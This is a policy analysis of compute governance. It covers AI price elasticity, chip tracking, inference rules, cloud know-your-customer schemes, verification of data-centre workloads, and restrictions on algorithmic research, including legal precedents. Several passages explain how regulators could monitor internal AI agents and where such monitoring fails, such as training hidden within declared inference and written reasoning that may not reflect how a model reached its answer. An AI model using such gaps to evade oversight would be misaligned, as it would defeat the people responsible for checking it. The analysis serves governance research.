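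The estimates of steep price declines apply to a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, so they are the right ones for judging how soon a fixed ability becomes affordable. Total demand depends more on what ordinary buyers pay, and most of them don't switch this way. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant during 2025 as customers moved to better models.

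### How strongly buyers respond

Demirer and colleagues also made one of the few estimates of elasticity for AI models. They compared daily price differences between providers of the same model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models from many companies, and found an elasticity just above 1. However, this measures demand for one provider's version of one model, and much of the response comes from customers switching providers. Elasticity for the whole market should be lower, so they see limited scope for a Jevons effect in the short run.

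For most of the period from 27 July to 14 August 2026, OpenRouter customers paid 90 per cent less for Luna and 60 per cent less for Terra, the mid-range GPT-5.6 model. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra, which implies elasticities of about 1.1 and 1.9. But much of this growth came from switching, with about three quarters of the models' gain in market share coming from OpenAI's competitors. The two models' combined share rose from 0.7 to 7.8 per cent. These figures imply that total traffic grew by at most about a third. A price cut can therefore greatly increase use of one company's models while the market's demand for compute changes little.

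*State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter data, describes overall demand as inelastic, with some sign of a Jevons effect for very cheap models, which developers built into many more products. Estimates for cloud computing are also mixed. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites elasticities of 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013, 0.63 to 0.94 on average in a more recent study, and about 0.5 in another. It found no estimates for compute in general.

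Short-run figures may miss the largest response to lower prices. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that when tokens become cheap, developers redesign their products to use more of them. For example, a company might replace a chatbot that answers once with an agent that makes dozens of calls to a model. Demirer and colleagues studied daily price changes, and a redesign takes longer than that. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that demand has no natural saturation point as long as more compute improves the answer. That claim is too strong, because returns diminish, and a customer will stop paying for extra tokens once the improvement is worth less than they cost. A long-run elasticity above 1 is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

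### What the growing totals show

Spending on compute has grown quickly despite falling prices. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in 2023. Alphabet alone plans to invest between $195 billion and $205 billion in 2026, according to Clubic's *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher*. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that the chip manufacturer TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion that year to expand capacity, and that its customers wanted still more.

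Spending is an imperfect measure of compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that memory now accounts for nearly two thirds of the component cost of AI chips, so a rise in memory prices would raise spending without adding any operations. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates growth in physical terms, with computing capacity increasing about 3.4-fold a year.

Electricity use is harder to disguise than spending. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 48,000 racks of its two leading systems, the GB200 and GB300, with 72 chips per rack. Assuming each rack draws 130 kilowatts, the racks would use about 6 gigawatts at full load, roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors. They made up only about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing supply. Newer chips also perform more operations per watt, so compute grows faster than the electricity it uses.

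The developers don't expect efficiency to let them buy fewer chips. When OpenAI announced Luna's lower price in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*, it wrote that meeting demand would take "both more compute and more productive compute".

None of this proves that efficiency caused the growth. New abilities attract customers who had no use for older models at any price. Investors pay for data centres years before they know how much revenue the buildings will earn. Companies competing to train the best model need more chips even when last year's abilities have become cheap. *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, in the Hindustan Times, cites Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of frontier training has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

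A rough calculation separates these causes. If d is the growth in demand that has nothing to do with price, then

growth in compute = g^(e−1) × hᵉ × d

The table uses 3 for g, the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues for running models, and 1.4 for h, the figure used earlier for chips. It shows how large d would have to be to explain growth of 3.4-fold a year.

| Elasticity | Effect of better algorithms | Effect of cheaper chips | Growth left for other causes |
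|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.72x | 1.3x | 3.7x |
| 1 | 1x | 1.4x | 2.4x |
| 1.5 | 1.7x | 1.7x | 1.2x |

All three rows are consistent with the same total. In the first row, better algorithms reduce the demand for compute by 28 per cent a year, but growth from other causes outweighs the reduction. Prices alone could explain the total only if the elasticity were about 1.6, which is higher than any of the market-wide estimates. The calculation is inconclusive because it ignores training and assumes that companies use all the capacity they build, but it suggests that causes other than price account for much of the growth.

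### Total compute as a point of control

Chip controls depend on demand for chips keeping up with supply, whatever drives that demand. When chips are scarce, a buyer who can't get them from the main suppliers will struggle to find them elsewhere, and an owner who diverts chips gives up the valuable work they could have done. If demand fell behind supply, that buyer could buy unwanted chips cheaply.

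Epoch AI thinks a shortage is likely if current trends continue. It roughly estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, three times as fast as capacity. It expects access to the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. The levels of demand and capacity are much less certain than the trends. Epoch AI put demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second, while the Nvidia racks alone could produce between 500 million and 20 billion, depending on the length of the conversations. Those ranges allow for either a serious shortage or a large surplus.

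Even when compute is plentiful, a country with a tenth of its rival's chips can run only about a tenth as many copies of the same model, however efficient their shared methods are. A limit on total compute therefore still matters where scale decides the outcome, such as running a very large number of agents or training the next leading model. It protects much less against a fixed capability that takes less and less compute to achieve.

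High prices for scarce compute also attract new chipmakers and cloud providers, so scarcity doesn't guarantee that a few companies will hold most of the compute. According to Epoch AI, the frontier laboratories did not yet use most AI compute in May 2026, so a rule that covered only them would have missed most of it. Regulators can control total compute better through chip sellers and data-centre operators.

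### When there are too many chips to track

The growth that keeps chips valuable also makes them harder to track. At the end of 2025, GB200 and GB300 racks contained about 3.4 million chips and made up about 40 per cent of supply, so the whole stock was equivalent to about 8.5 million such chips. If it grew 3.4-fold a year, the stock would be equivalent to nearly 100 million of them by the end of 2027, though the number of physical chips would rise more slowly because new ones are faster.

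Suppose that a tracking system loses one chip in a thousand. In 2025 that would have been the equivalent of 8,500 chips. At 40 per cent of a rated speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, they could perform

8,500 × 10¹⁵ × 7.9 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

in three months, nearly seven times the European threshold. The same error rate would lose almost 12 times as much compute two years later, and better algorithms would make each lost chip more useful.

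A secret training run of that size would still need about 120 racks and 15 megawatts, usually in one place, which gives investigators something to look for. Running a finished model doesn't require such a site. Based on Epoch AI's figures, a single rack could handle roughly 11,000 short conversations at once with a leading open-weight model, each producing 35 tokens a second. With the very long contexts common in agent work, it could handle about 300. A group with a few racks could therefore run a substantial operation without visibly changing the total.

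A collapse in AI spending would make chips even harder to track. Failed data-centre companies would sell their chips to any buyer, and a regulator that had recorded only the original purchasers would no longer know where the chips were.

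## Governing inference and deployment directly

A regulator who can't track every chip could instead look at how people use chips. Current legal thresholds are based on training compute, so a rule on inference would need a different basis. It could apply to the compute used for each task, the total compute devoted to one model, the number of copies running at once, or the customer who pays for the compute.

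### Choosing a unit

Suppose three organisations run the same model, which has 10¹¹ active parameters and writes 35 tokens a second in each conversation:

- A popular chatbot gives a billion answers a day, each 1,000 tokens long.
- A small team spends one day on a single problem, making 10,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each.
- A laboratory keeps 10,000 research agents working around the clock, and each agent finishes one task a day.

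| | Compute per task | Total compute in a year | Copies running at once | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular chatbot | 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 330,000 | One company, with millions of users of its own |
| Small team | 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 33 | One small account |
| Internal agents | 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10,000 | None, if the laboratory owns its chips |

Of the four measures, compute per task comes closest to measuring capability, and the small team ranks first on it. But providers meter requests rather than tasks, so the team's attempts look like 10,000 ordinary requests unless someone reads them and notices that they all concern the same problem.

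The chatbot uses the most total compute, nearly four million times as much as the team, so a threshold low enough to cover the team would also cover a vast number of ordinary businesses. Counting operations also understates how much hardware the laboratory's agents need. The agents perform only a thirtieth as many operations as the chatbot, but their very long contexts fill the chips' memory. By the previous section's estimates, which are for a different model, the agents would need about 33 racks and the chatbot, with its short conversations, about 30. If a law limits total use, chip-hours would therefore be a better unit than FLOP.

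The number of copies matters most for harms that depend on scale, such as attacking thousands of computer systems at once. A simple count would still be far higher for the chatbot than for the laboratory. The regulator could single out the agents by counting only copies that work for hours without human involvement, but it would depend on the laboratory's own records. The law would also have to define a copy, because one set of parameters in memory can serve hundreds of conversations.

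A rule based on customers can cover a small team that rents computing power or pays for access to a model. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access already works partly this way, because it depends on which companies a data centre serves. But a laboratory that owns its chips has no outside supplier to identify it, and a cloud company that hosts a chatbot doesn't usually know who the chatbot's users are.

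No single unit works for all three cases. Customer checks suit rented computing, while chip-hours and agent counts suit a laboratory's internal use. Compute per task is more useful for deciding how thoroughly to test a model than for deciding who needs a licence.

### Declaring and testing inference budgets

Lawmakers could also add inference to the existing thresholds. Adding the operations together would achieve little, because a single answer takes so much less compute than training. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues suggest a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute, the same form as Ord's rule of thumb. With Ord's weight of 0.7,

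training equivalent = training compute × (inference relative to normal use)^0.7

A model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ once its users ran it for (10/6)^(1/0.7) ≈ 2.1 times as long as normal. Its legal status would then depend on how users run it after release. A law could avoid this only by fixing the amount of inference in advance, for instance at the highest setting the developer offers.

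Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes three reforms that start from this idea:

1. Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget that a customer can select for one call to the model. Signed technical specifications and logs would let auditors check the declaration.
2. Developers would test for dangerous capabilities at several inference budgets, up to the maximum available after release.
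3. In high-risk applications, developers would keep the model's full reasoning and show it to auditors on request. They would also disclose any training methods likely to make the written reasoning a less faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

The second reform is the most valuable because a test with a small budget can miss what a model does with a large one. The first is easier to enforce but less informative. The small team makes 10,000 attempts, but each would fit within a budget of 10,000 tokens. Caparelli Piochi recognises a similar problem with agents, which may call a model hundreds of times during one task.

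Developers testing at the maximum budget therefore can't test everything a user might do. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe a more practical standard in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. Developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. For example, a developer might test what a few people could achieve with $10,000 of inference in a month, then repeat the test as prices fall.

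An auditor could read a complete log and still misunderstand the model, because its written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined its answer. The log would at least record how many tokens the model used and which actions it took.

Caparelli Piochi proposes adding the reforms to the European code of practice for general-purpose models and argues that none of them needs a research breakthrough. That is probably right, but the code's safety commitments would not apply to DeepSeek-R1, the paper's example of a strong model below the threshold, unless the Commission designated it. The reforms also don't cover what a distilled model learns from its teacher, as Caparelli Piochi acknowledges.

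### Cloud providers and their customers

Cloud providers are an obvious place to apply rules on inference, because they control the chips most customers rent. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes four roles for them: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and acting against those who break the rules. Providers can already see how much compute a customer uses and tell whether a workload is training or inference, without reading confidential data.

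*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) borrows from the checks that banks make on their customers. Compute providers would record a company's name, legal form and proof of incorporation, ask why it wants the compute, and investigate anyone the company sublets it to. They would then watch for unexpected growth and for use that doesn't match the stated purpose. They would also keep records of the large requests they granted or refused and share information about attempts to evade the rules.

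That scheme was written with training in mind. One of its warning signs is a customer who claims to be deploying a model but whose usage looks like training. To govern inference, the regulator would have to find dangerous use within usage that looks normal. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) adds that large training runs are long jobs run by a few identifiable customers, while inference consists of enormous numbers of small requests, many generated by software.

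Banks monitor large numbers of transactions, so volume alone doesn't rule out oversight of inference. But inference providers have no comparable system yet. Ansari notes that the anti-money-laundering system took some thirty years to build, adjusts its reporting thresholds over time and depends on cooperation between more than 200 jurisdictions.

Goemans and colleagues consider evidence from the customer's identity, the content of requests and unusual patterns of compute use, and think these work best together. If software finds signs of dangerous content and the customer's compute use has also jumped, the provider might have grounds to inspect selected logs, unless the customer is verified and the activity fits its known business.

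Combining signals can reduce the number of false alarms investigators must review, as a rough calculation shows. If a filter checks the chatbot's billion daily answers and wrongly flags one in 10,000, it produces 100,000 false alarms a day. If investigators review only flags from accounts with a sudden rise in compute use, and one in 1,000 of the false alarms comes from such an account, they have about 100 left to review. But they will also miss harmful users whose compute use did not rise noticeably.

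Such users may be common. The small team's whole project takes as much compute as 100,000 chatbot answers, or one ten-thousandth of the chatbot's daily total. Goemans and colleagues doubt that the inference needed for misuse will stay unusual enough for a cloud provider to notice. Customer identification is still useful because it lets investigators trace an account after a warning or an incident, even if automated monitoring didn't flag it.

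### Agents inside the laboratory

A company that runs a model on its own chips can avoid outside scrutiny altogether. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that governments can't reliably tell which systems companies use internally, what those systems can do or whether staff follow the stated safety rules. Most legal duties begin when a company releases a system to outsiders.

California's SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. European law is less clear. Ansari cites a legal analysis that finds the AI Act covers internal systems with only narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out how those duties would apply to inference. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that regulators could in theory read some existing frameworks as covering internal use,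 while other experts see a possible loophole.

A reporting duty could begin when a company devotes more than a set number of chip-hours a month to agents working on its own research. The company should be able to find this figure in the records it uses to allocate chips. It would also need to report what the agents are allowed to do, because ten thousand agents that summarise papers pose less risk than a hundred that can rewrite the company's software and start training runs. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* warns that, for systems with such powers, no single check of inputs or outputs captures the combined risk.

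This would give regulators information they lack now, with little burden on the few companies involved, but it wouldn't let them verify that information.

### Verifying what a data centre runs

To check such reports, inspectors could use compute accounting. The operator declares every job its chips performed, and the inspectors confirm the declarations and compare the total with what the data centre could have done:

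possible undeclared compute = total capacity − verified compute

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this mainly as a way to rule out secret training runs. An inspector could use a data centre that both sides trust to rerun a sample of the declared jobs and check whether the results match. The operator keeps its models and data private from everyone else.

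Inference requires more exact accounting than training. A data centre with 10,000 chips of the kind in the racks above could perform about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months. If inspectors verified 95 per cent of this, the remaining 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be too little for a training run above the European threshold. But that remainder is equivalent to 500 chips, which could run about 2,000 agents with long contexts for the whole three months.

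Some checks on training also have no equivalent for inference. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), an inspector can test whether a developer used its training data in the declared order, partly because models retain recent data better. Inference leaves no such trace because it doesn't change the model. The inspector could instead require every model used for large-scale inference to have a declared training history, which would link the deployment check to the earlier training check.

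Special hardware could make this easier. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that issue receipts for inference jobs. A receipt could confirm that a particular approved model ran with its safeguards on, without revealing the user's question. Inspectors might also measure the electric current a chip draws from outside. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses such recordings from an Nvidia H200, including cases where someone hid periods of training within declared inference.

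An inspector needs to know which model is running as well as whether the computation is training or inference. Ansari's companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), says that monitors can currently distinguish training from inference but may find this harder as the two computations become more alike. Reinforcement learning already makes the distinction less clear.

### How ready the tools are

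Ansari's *Beyond Training* (September 2026) is the most systematic survey of these tools. It covers twenty mechanisms: six for monitoring inference, seven for verifying claims about it and seven for restricting it. Ansari rated each one on a four-point scale, using documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

| Readiness | Meaning | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology | 15 | Token metering, account identification, output filters, rate limits |
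| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration | 2 | Secure hardware that confirms which model ran |
| Requires research | Important parts are missing, perhaps for five to ten years | 2 | Cryptographic proof that a model produced an answer |
| Speculative | Only an academic concept | 1 | Energy use per request as a regulatory signal |

Providers built most of these fifteen tools for billing, security and managing demand, and Ansari counts a tool as deployable even if no regulator could yet rely on it. Published test results count, for example, although the developer can choose which to publish and no independent party has to confirm them.

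Ansari therefore also rated the mechanisms against developers, deployers, users and people who fine-tune models, each at three levels of capability. Thirteen of the twenty are adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against a user with the resources of a state. None is adequate against a state that deploys the model itself. Secure hardware, signed records of an agent's actions and rate limits give partial protection in that case, and the other seventeen fail. The partial rating for rate limits seems generous, since a state with its own data centres can set its own limits.

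The ratings rest largely on one person's judgement. A second rater checked the readiness ratings for seven mechanisms, agreed on five and differed by one point on the other two. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.74 when larger disagreements counted more heavily and 0.53 when all counted equally. Nobody independently checked the ratings of how well the mechanisms work against different adversaries, which is where the finding about states comes from. That finding is still convincing, because most of the mechanisms require the cooperation of whoever runs the platform.

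The same dependence matters for private laboratories. A laboratory that monitors its own agents lacks even the partial independence that a cloud company has from a customer it monitors. Existing tools can produce the records for internal reporting, but outside auditors would have to determine whether those records are complete.

### Privacy, open models and the need for large clusters

Monitoring inference raises a much stronger privacy objection than monitoring training, because people ask chatbots about their health, work and relationships. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to communications surveillance and considers it unresolved whether privacy laws would permit enough monitoring to be effective. Goemans and colleagues note that critics consider even identifying cloud companies' customers incompatible with some privacy rules.

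Regulators can reduce the intrusion by collecting only account details and compute totals, and by requiring a specific reason before anyone reads content. But they can learn little about purpose from totals, because a company searching its own software for flaws and a criminal searching someone else's may use the same model for the same number of hours. Monitoring everyone lightly and checking very large accounts more closely seems easier to justify than reading everyone's requests, though it will miss small groups.

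Open-weight models are harder to govern because when someone runs one on private hardware, no provider can check the user's identity, apply filters or suspend access. Goemans and colleagues cite a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, small enough to run on a gaming computer, that matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini by repeatedly combining its own attempts.

Supporters of compute governance can reply that the most dangerous uses will still need large clusters. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is a useful point of control for deployment as well as development. The gains from extra inference also level off, as Ruiloba Portilla found, so a small model on a private computer may never match a leading one.

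This reply is stronger for large numbers of agents than for small ones. At about 300 long-context agents per rack, a million agents would need about 3,300 racks and 430 megawatts, which would be very hard to hide. Ten thousand agents would need 33 racks and about 4 megawatts, which is small for a data centre. Ord also points out that the racks wouldn't all have to be in one place.

The need for large clusters therefore limits anyone who wants to run a huge workforce of AI agents, but it barely limits the small team, whose 10,000 attempts need only a single server. If an open-weight model is good enough for the team's task, the last chance to control access is before the developer publishes the model's parameters.

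## Restricting algorithmic know-how

Training methods resemble published model parameters in one respect: once they are public, nobody can take them back. Some researchers therefore argue that governments will have to control knowledge as well as chips. Their argument runs:

1. A given capability takes less compute each year because researchers find better methods.
2. These methods spread, and nobody can recall them.
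3. A limit on compute will therefore stop working eventually, unless governments slow the discovery of new methods or keep them secret.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) takes this argument furthest. The paper, from MIRI, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor those above 10²² and keep any cluster larger than 16 H100s in a supervised facility. On the paper's assumptions, 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

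If methods improve threefold a year, about five chips could do the same job after one year, and fewer than two after two years. At tenfold a year, fewer than two would be enough after one year. Inspectors would soon have to monitor home computers, and Scher and colleagues think doing so would be wrong even if it is possible. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. By one estimate, the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual threefold rate, and another jump like that could come without warning.

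The first premise is mostly right, but distillation also saves compute, and it needs an existing model more than a new idea. Whether the conclusion holds depends on the purpose of the limit. A threshold that identifies the leading developers can rise with the frontier and still work however many new methods appear, but a limit meant to prevent anyone from obtaining a fixed capability can't rise that way without failing at its purpose.

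### Does limiting compute also limit ideas?

Researchers need compute to test algorithmic ideas. If they need a lot of it, chip controls would also slow efficiency gains, and separate controls on knowledge might be unnecessary.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware. The table gives six examples, with hardware converted to H100s at his rate of about 10¹⁵ operations a second per H100.

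| Innovation | Purpose | Operations in experiments | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer | Basic architecture | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
| AdamW | Optimizer | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.3 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps numbers in the network stable | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention | Reduces memory traffic | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| ZeRO | Spreads training across many chips | Negligible | 50 |

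At the speed assumed in earlier sections, a single H100 could repeat all the experiments in the Transformer paper in about 28 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation to develop. They perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so they need only a brief test, though sometimes on many chips.

Barnett then found that limiting researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would limiting their hardware to eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls probably won't slow it in rival countries.

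Losing half the innovations could still slow progress considerably. If the lost half accounted for half of all progress on a logarithmic scale, a rate of 10x a year would fall to about 3.2x, and a small group could afford a capability that is now 100 times too expensive in four years instead of two. But Barnett counts innovations without weighing their importance, and neither cap would have prevented the Transformer.

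It is also unclear whether his estimates are too high or too low. Researchers with less compute would use it more carefully, so the caps might block fewer ideas than he calculates. But published papers leave out failed experiments and much of the later work that shows whether a method still helps in large models, so the caps might instead block more. The catalogue covers only pre-training methods in open models, so it omits reasoning methods and anything closed laboratories have not published.

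The compute needed to develop algorithmic innovations is also rising. Among innovations that required a significant amount, total compute grew about 2.5-fold a year and the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. If this continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might slow research noticeably. Barnett's conclusion about export controls is therefore better supported for past years than for the next few.

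### Ideas that work only at scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides innovations into two kinds. Compute-independent advances help models of any size, while compute-dependent ones help mainly large models and may make small ones worse. Josephson's essay draws on this paper but gives the size of the test model as 165 million parameters. The paper reports two models, of about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

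The team trained each model for 50,000 steps, with and without each change. They measured the gain by dividing the number of steps the unchanged model took to reach a given error by the number the changed model took.

| Change | Expected type | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
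| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

These results are weak evidence for the distinction. The supposedly independent gains shrank by nearly half in the larger model, and the dependent changes never became beneficial. Two scores also conflict with the paper's method. In the larger model, multi-query and sparse attention ended with a lower error than the ordinary model, so they should have scored above 1. Even the larger model is tiny by current standards, and the team stopped training long before the models had finished improving.

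The case for distinguishing compute-dependent from compute-independent advances therefore depends on older papers. Sanderson and colleagues use these papers to estimate that the Transformer gave a gain of 20x to 50x and mixture-of-experts 7x to 11x, compared with less than 2x for each compute-independent advance. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 per cent of the total historical gain, and he expects chip controls to slow the discovery of such advances.

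But the Transformer estimate comes from the original 2017 paper, whose experiments would take about 28 hours on a single H100. Researchers found the most important idea in the field, and measured a large gain from it, with very little compute by today's standards, though they needed far more to exploit it fully. Limits on compute may therefore affect who can exploit a major idea more than who discovers it.

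Tom Davidson, another researcher, argues that developers can predict large-scale results from small experiments. Josephson replies that even a small experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. Barnett's growth figures support Josephson and suggest that the best-equipped laboratories will find a larger share of future algorithmic ideas. Even so, a government that wants a compute limit to last for decades can't rely on the limit to stop new ideas.

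### From company secrets to research bans

The mildest way to restrict algorithmic know-how is to help companies protect their own. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that American law protects a trade secret if it is valuable because it is not generally known and its owner takes reasonable precautions to keep it secret. Governments could demand stronger precautions, such as better defences against hackers and limits on which employees see the full training recipe.

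Secrecy delays followers but does not slow the company that holds the secret. It can also lead several companies to spend money on the same discovery. Regulators will also learn less about how efficient a developer's methods are if the developer publishes nothing.

Publication restraint goes further by asking researchers outside companies to hold back results. American cryptographers tried this in the early 1980s, after a public quarrel with the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Authors could send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the agency reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and that both cases ended in agreement.

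Wallerstein doubted that other fields could copy the scheme. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the subject as well as they did. By comparison, the main AI conferences draw about 70,000 people. The NSA also feared that one "blockbuster" paper could slip through, and Scher and colleagues have the same worry about another breakthrough like the Transformer.

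Export controls can cover knowledge as well as goods. Under the American "deemed export" rule, a company needs a licence to share controlled technology with a foreign national, even inside the United States. If this rule were applied to training methods, a laboratory could need licences to share them with its foreign staff. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also lets the government forbid inventors to disclose the contents of their patent applications, but it would not cover AI methods that nobody tries to patent.

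MIRI's proposed agreement, the most severe option, would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on training across scattered sites and designing better AI chips. An international body would classify each activity as prohibited or controlled. Governments could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

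*The Closing Window*, Barnett's 2026 study, explains why a government might consider such a drastic step. It sorts the ways states could lose the ability to restrain AI by how easily they could undo the damage. It rates continued algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse, and a failure of research restrictions as only "difficult". These ratings are Barnett's judgement, but the first is hard to dispute, because governments can't make people forget a method the way they can confiscate chips.

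Barnett thinks some limits on research would probably be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months. Yet none of his five recommendations for today restricts research. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop monitoring hardware, follow AI capabilities and pursue diplomacy. It makes sense to start with these steps because they are useful under many policies, while a research ban has little purpose unless governments have also agreed to stop large training runs.

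### Free speech and the American precedents

American courts are hostile to prior restraint, which means banning speech before it is published. In the best-known exception, a federal judge in 1979 stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The First Amendment Encyclopedia reports that he wrote that mistakenly ruling for the magazine "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He relied partly on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it.

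According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the government argued that it could censor even facts already in the public domain if someone combined them in a dangerous way. Other newspapers then published the information, the government dropped the case, and the article appeared that November. No higher court ruled on whether ideas can be "born secret", so the case is a weak precedent for controlling AI research. It also shows how hard it is to contain an idea that several people can work out.

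Cryptography is a closer parallel to AI because it was useful to businesses as well as armies. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued over export rules that restricted his encryption program. In 1997 a district court ruled that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, and a three-judge appeal panel upheld that decision in May 1999, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. That September the appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The panel's decision therefore carries little weight.

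During Bernstein's case, the State Department said its rules covered his source code and instructions but not his academic paper, according to the opinion reproduced by LWN. The same distinction would seriously weaken controls on AI methods, because a competent engineer can often rebuild a training method from a paper.

Courts have mostly not ruled on whether patent secrecy orders are constitutional. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) reported that a court dismissed the free-speech claim in one challenge because the government had already lifted the orders. In 1978, after public protests, the government withdrew an order against George Davida, a computer scientist who had faced up to two years in prison for discussing his own encryption device.

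A ban on efficiency research would be harder to defend than the order against *The Progressive*. The judge in that case saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details of a bomb. But the public has many good reasons to want cheaper AI, and the government would have to connect a general improvement in training to a specific and serious harm.

### The costs of secrecy and the difficulty of checking it

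The best evidence on how secrecy hinders later invention comes from the Second World War, when the United States ordered inventors to keep about 11,200 patent applications secret. Daniel Gross compared inventions that stayed secret for several years with those filed near the end of the war, which became public sooner. Later patents were nearly 15 per cent more likely to cite the second group, after adjusting for the same difference among ordinary patents, according to NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* (2019). The orders also appear to have kept the technology out of public view, as intended.

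Someone who wants to slow AI is partly aiming for less follow-on invention, but the loss would also affect harmless uses. A method that halves the cost of training a general model may do the same for a model that reads medical scans, and officials could not release it for medical use without also releasing it for general models. Davida objected to the cryptography scheme on similar grounds, arguing that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge with a direct application.

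Inspectors would also have trouble finding illegal research. MIRI's proposed agreement would allow unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100s, and half that limit would have permitted about half the innovations in Barnett's catalogue. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that the United States and China monitor researchers as well as chips. The two countries would interview people who had worked on restricted topics or in neighbouring fields, track their job changes, and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

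Monitoring the people who have algorithmic know-how is more practical if only a few of them matter. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to progress at the frontier. If a government recruited many of them for a secret project, it might struggle to hide their disappearance. But millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and an important idea could come from someone who wasn't being monitored.

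Researchers can also move to countries that refuse inspections, and states may not open classified programmes to their rivals. Penalties alone could encourage people to leave. Scher and colleagues point to a 1994 programme that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work, and similar payments would probably cost little compared with monitoring chips worldwide. Payments would not prevent independent rediscovery, which can happen quickly once people know that something is possible. DeepSeek released its reasoning model four months after OpenAI's o1, although OpenAI had kept its method secret.

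### When AI systems do the research

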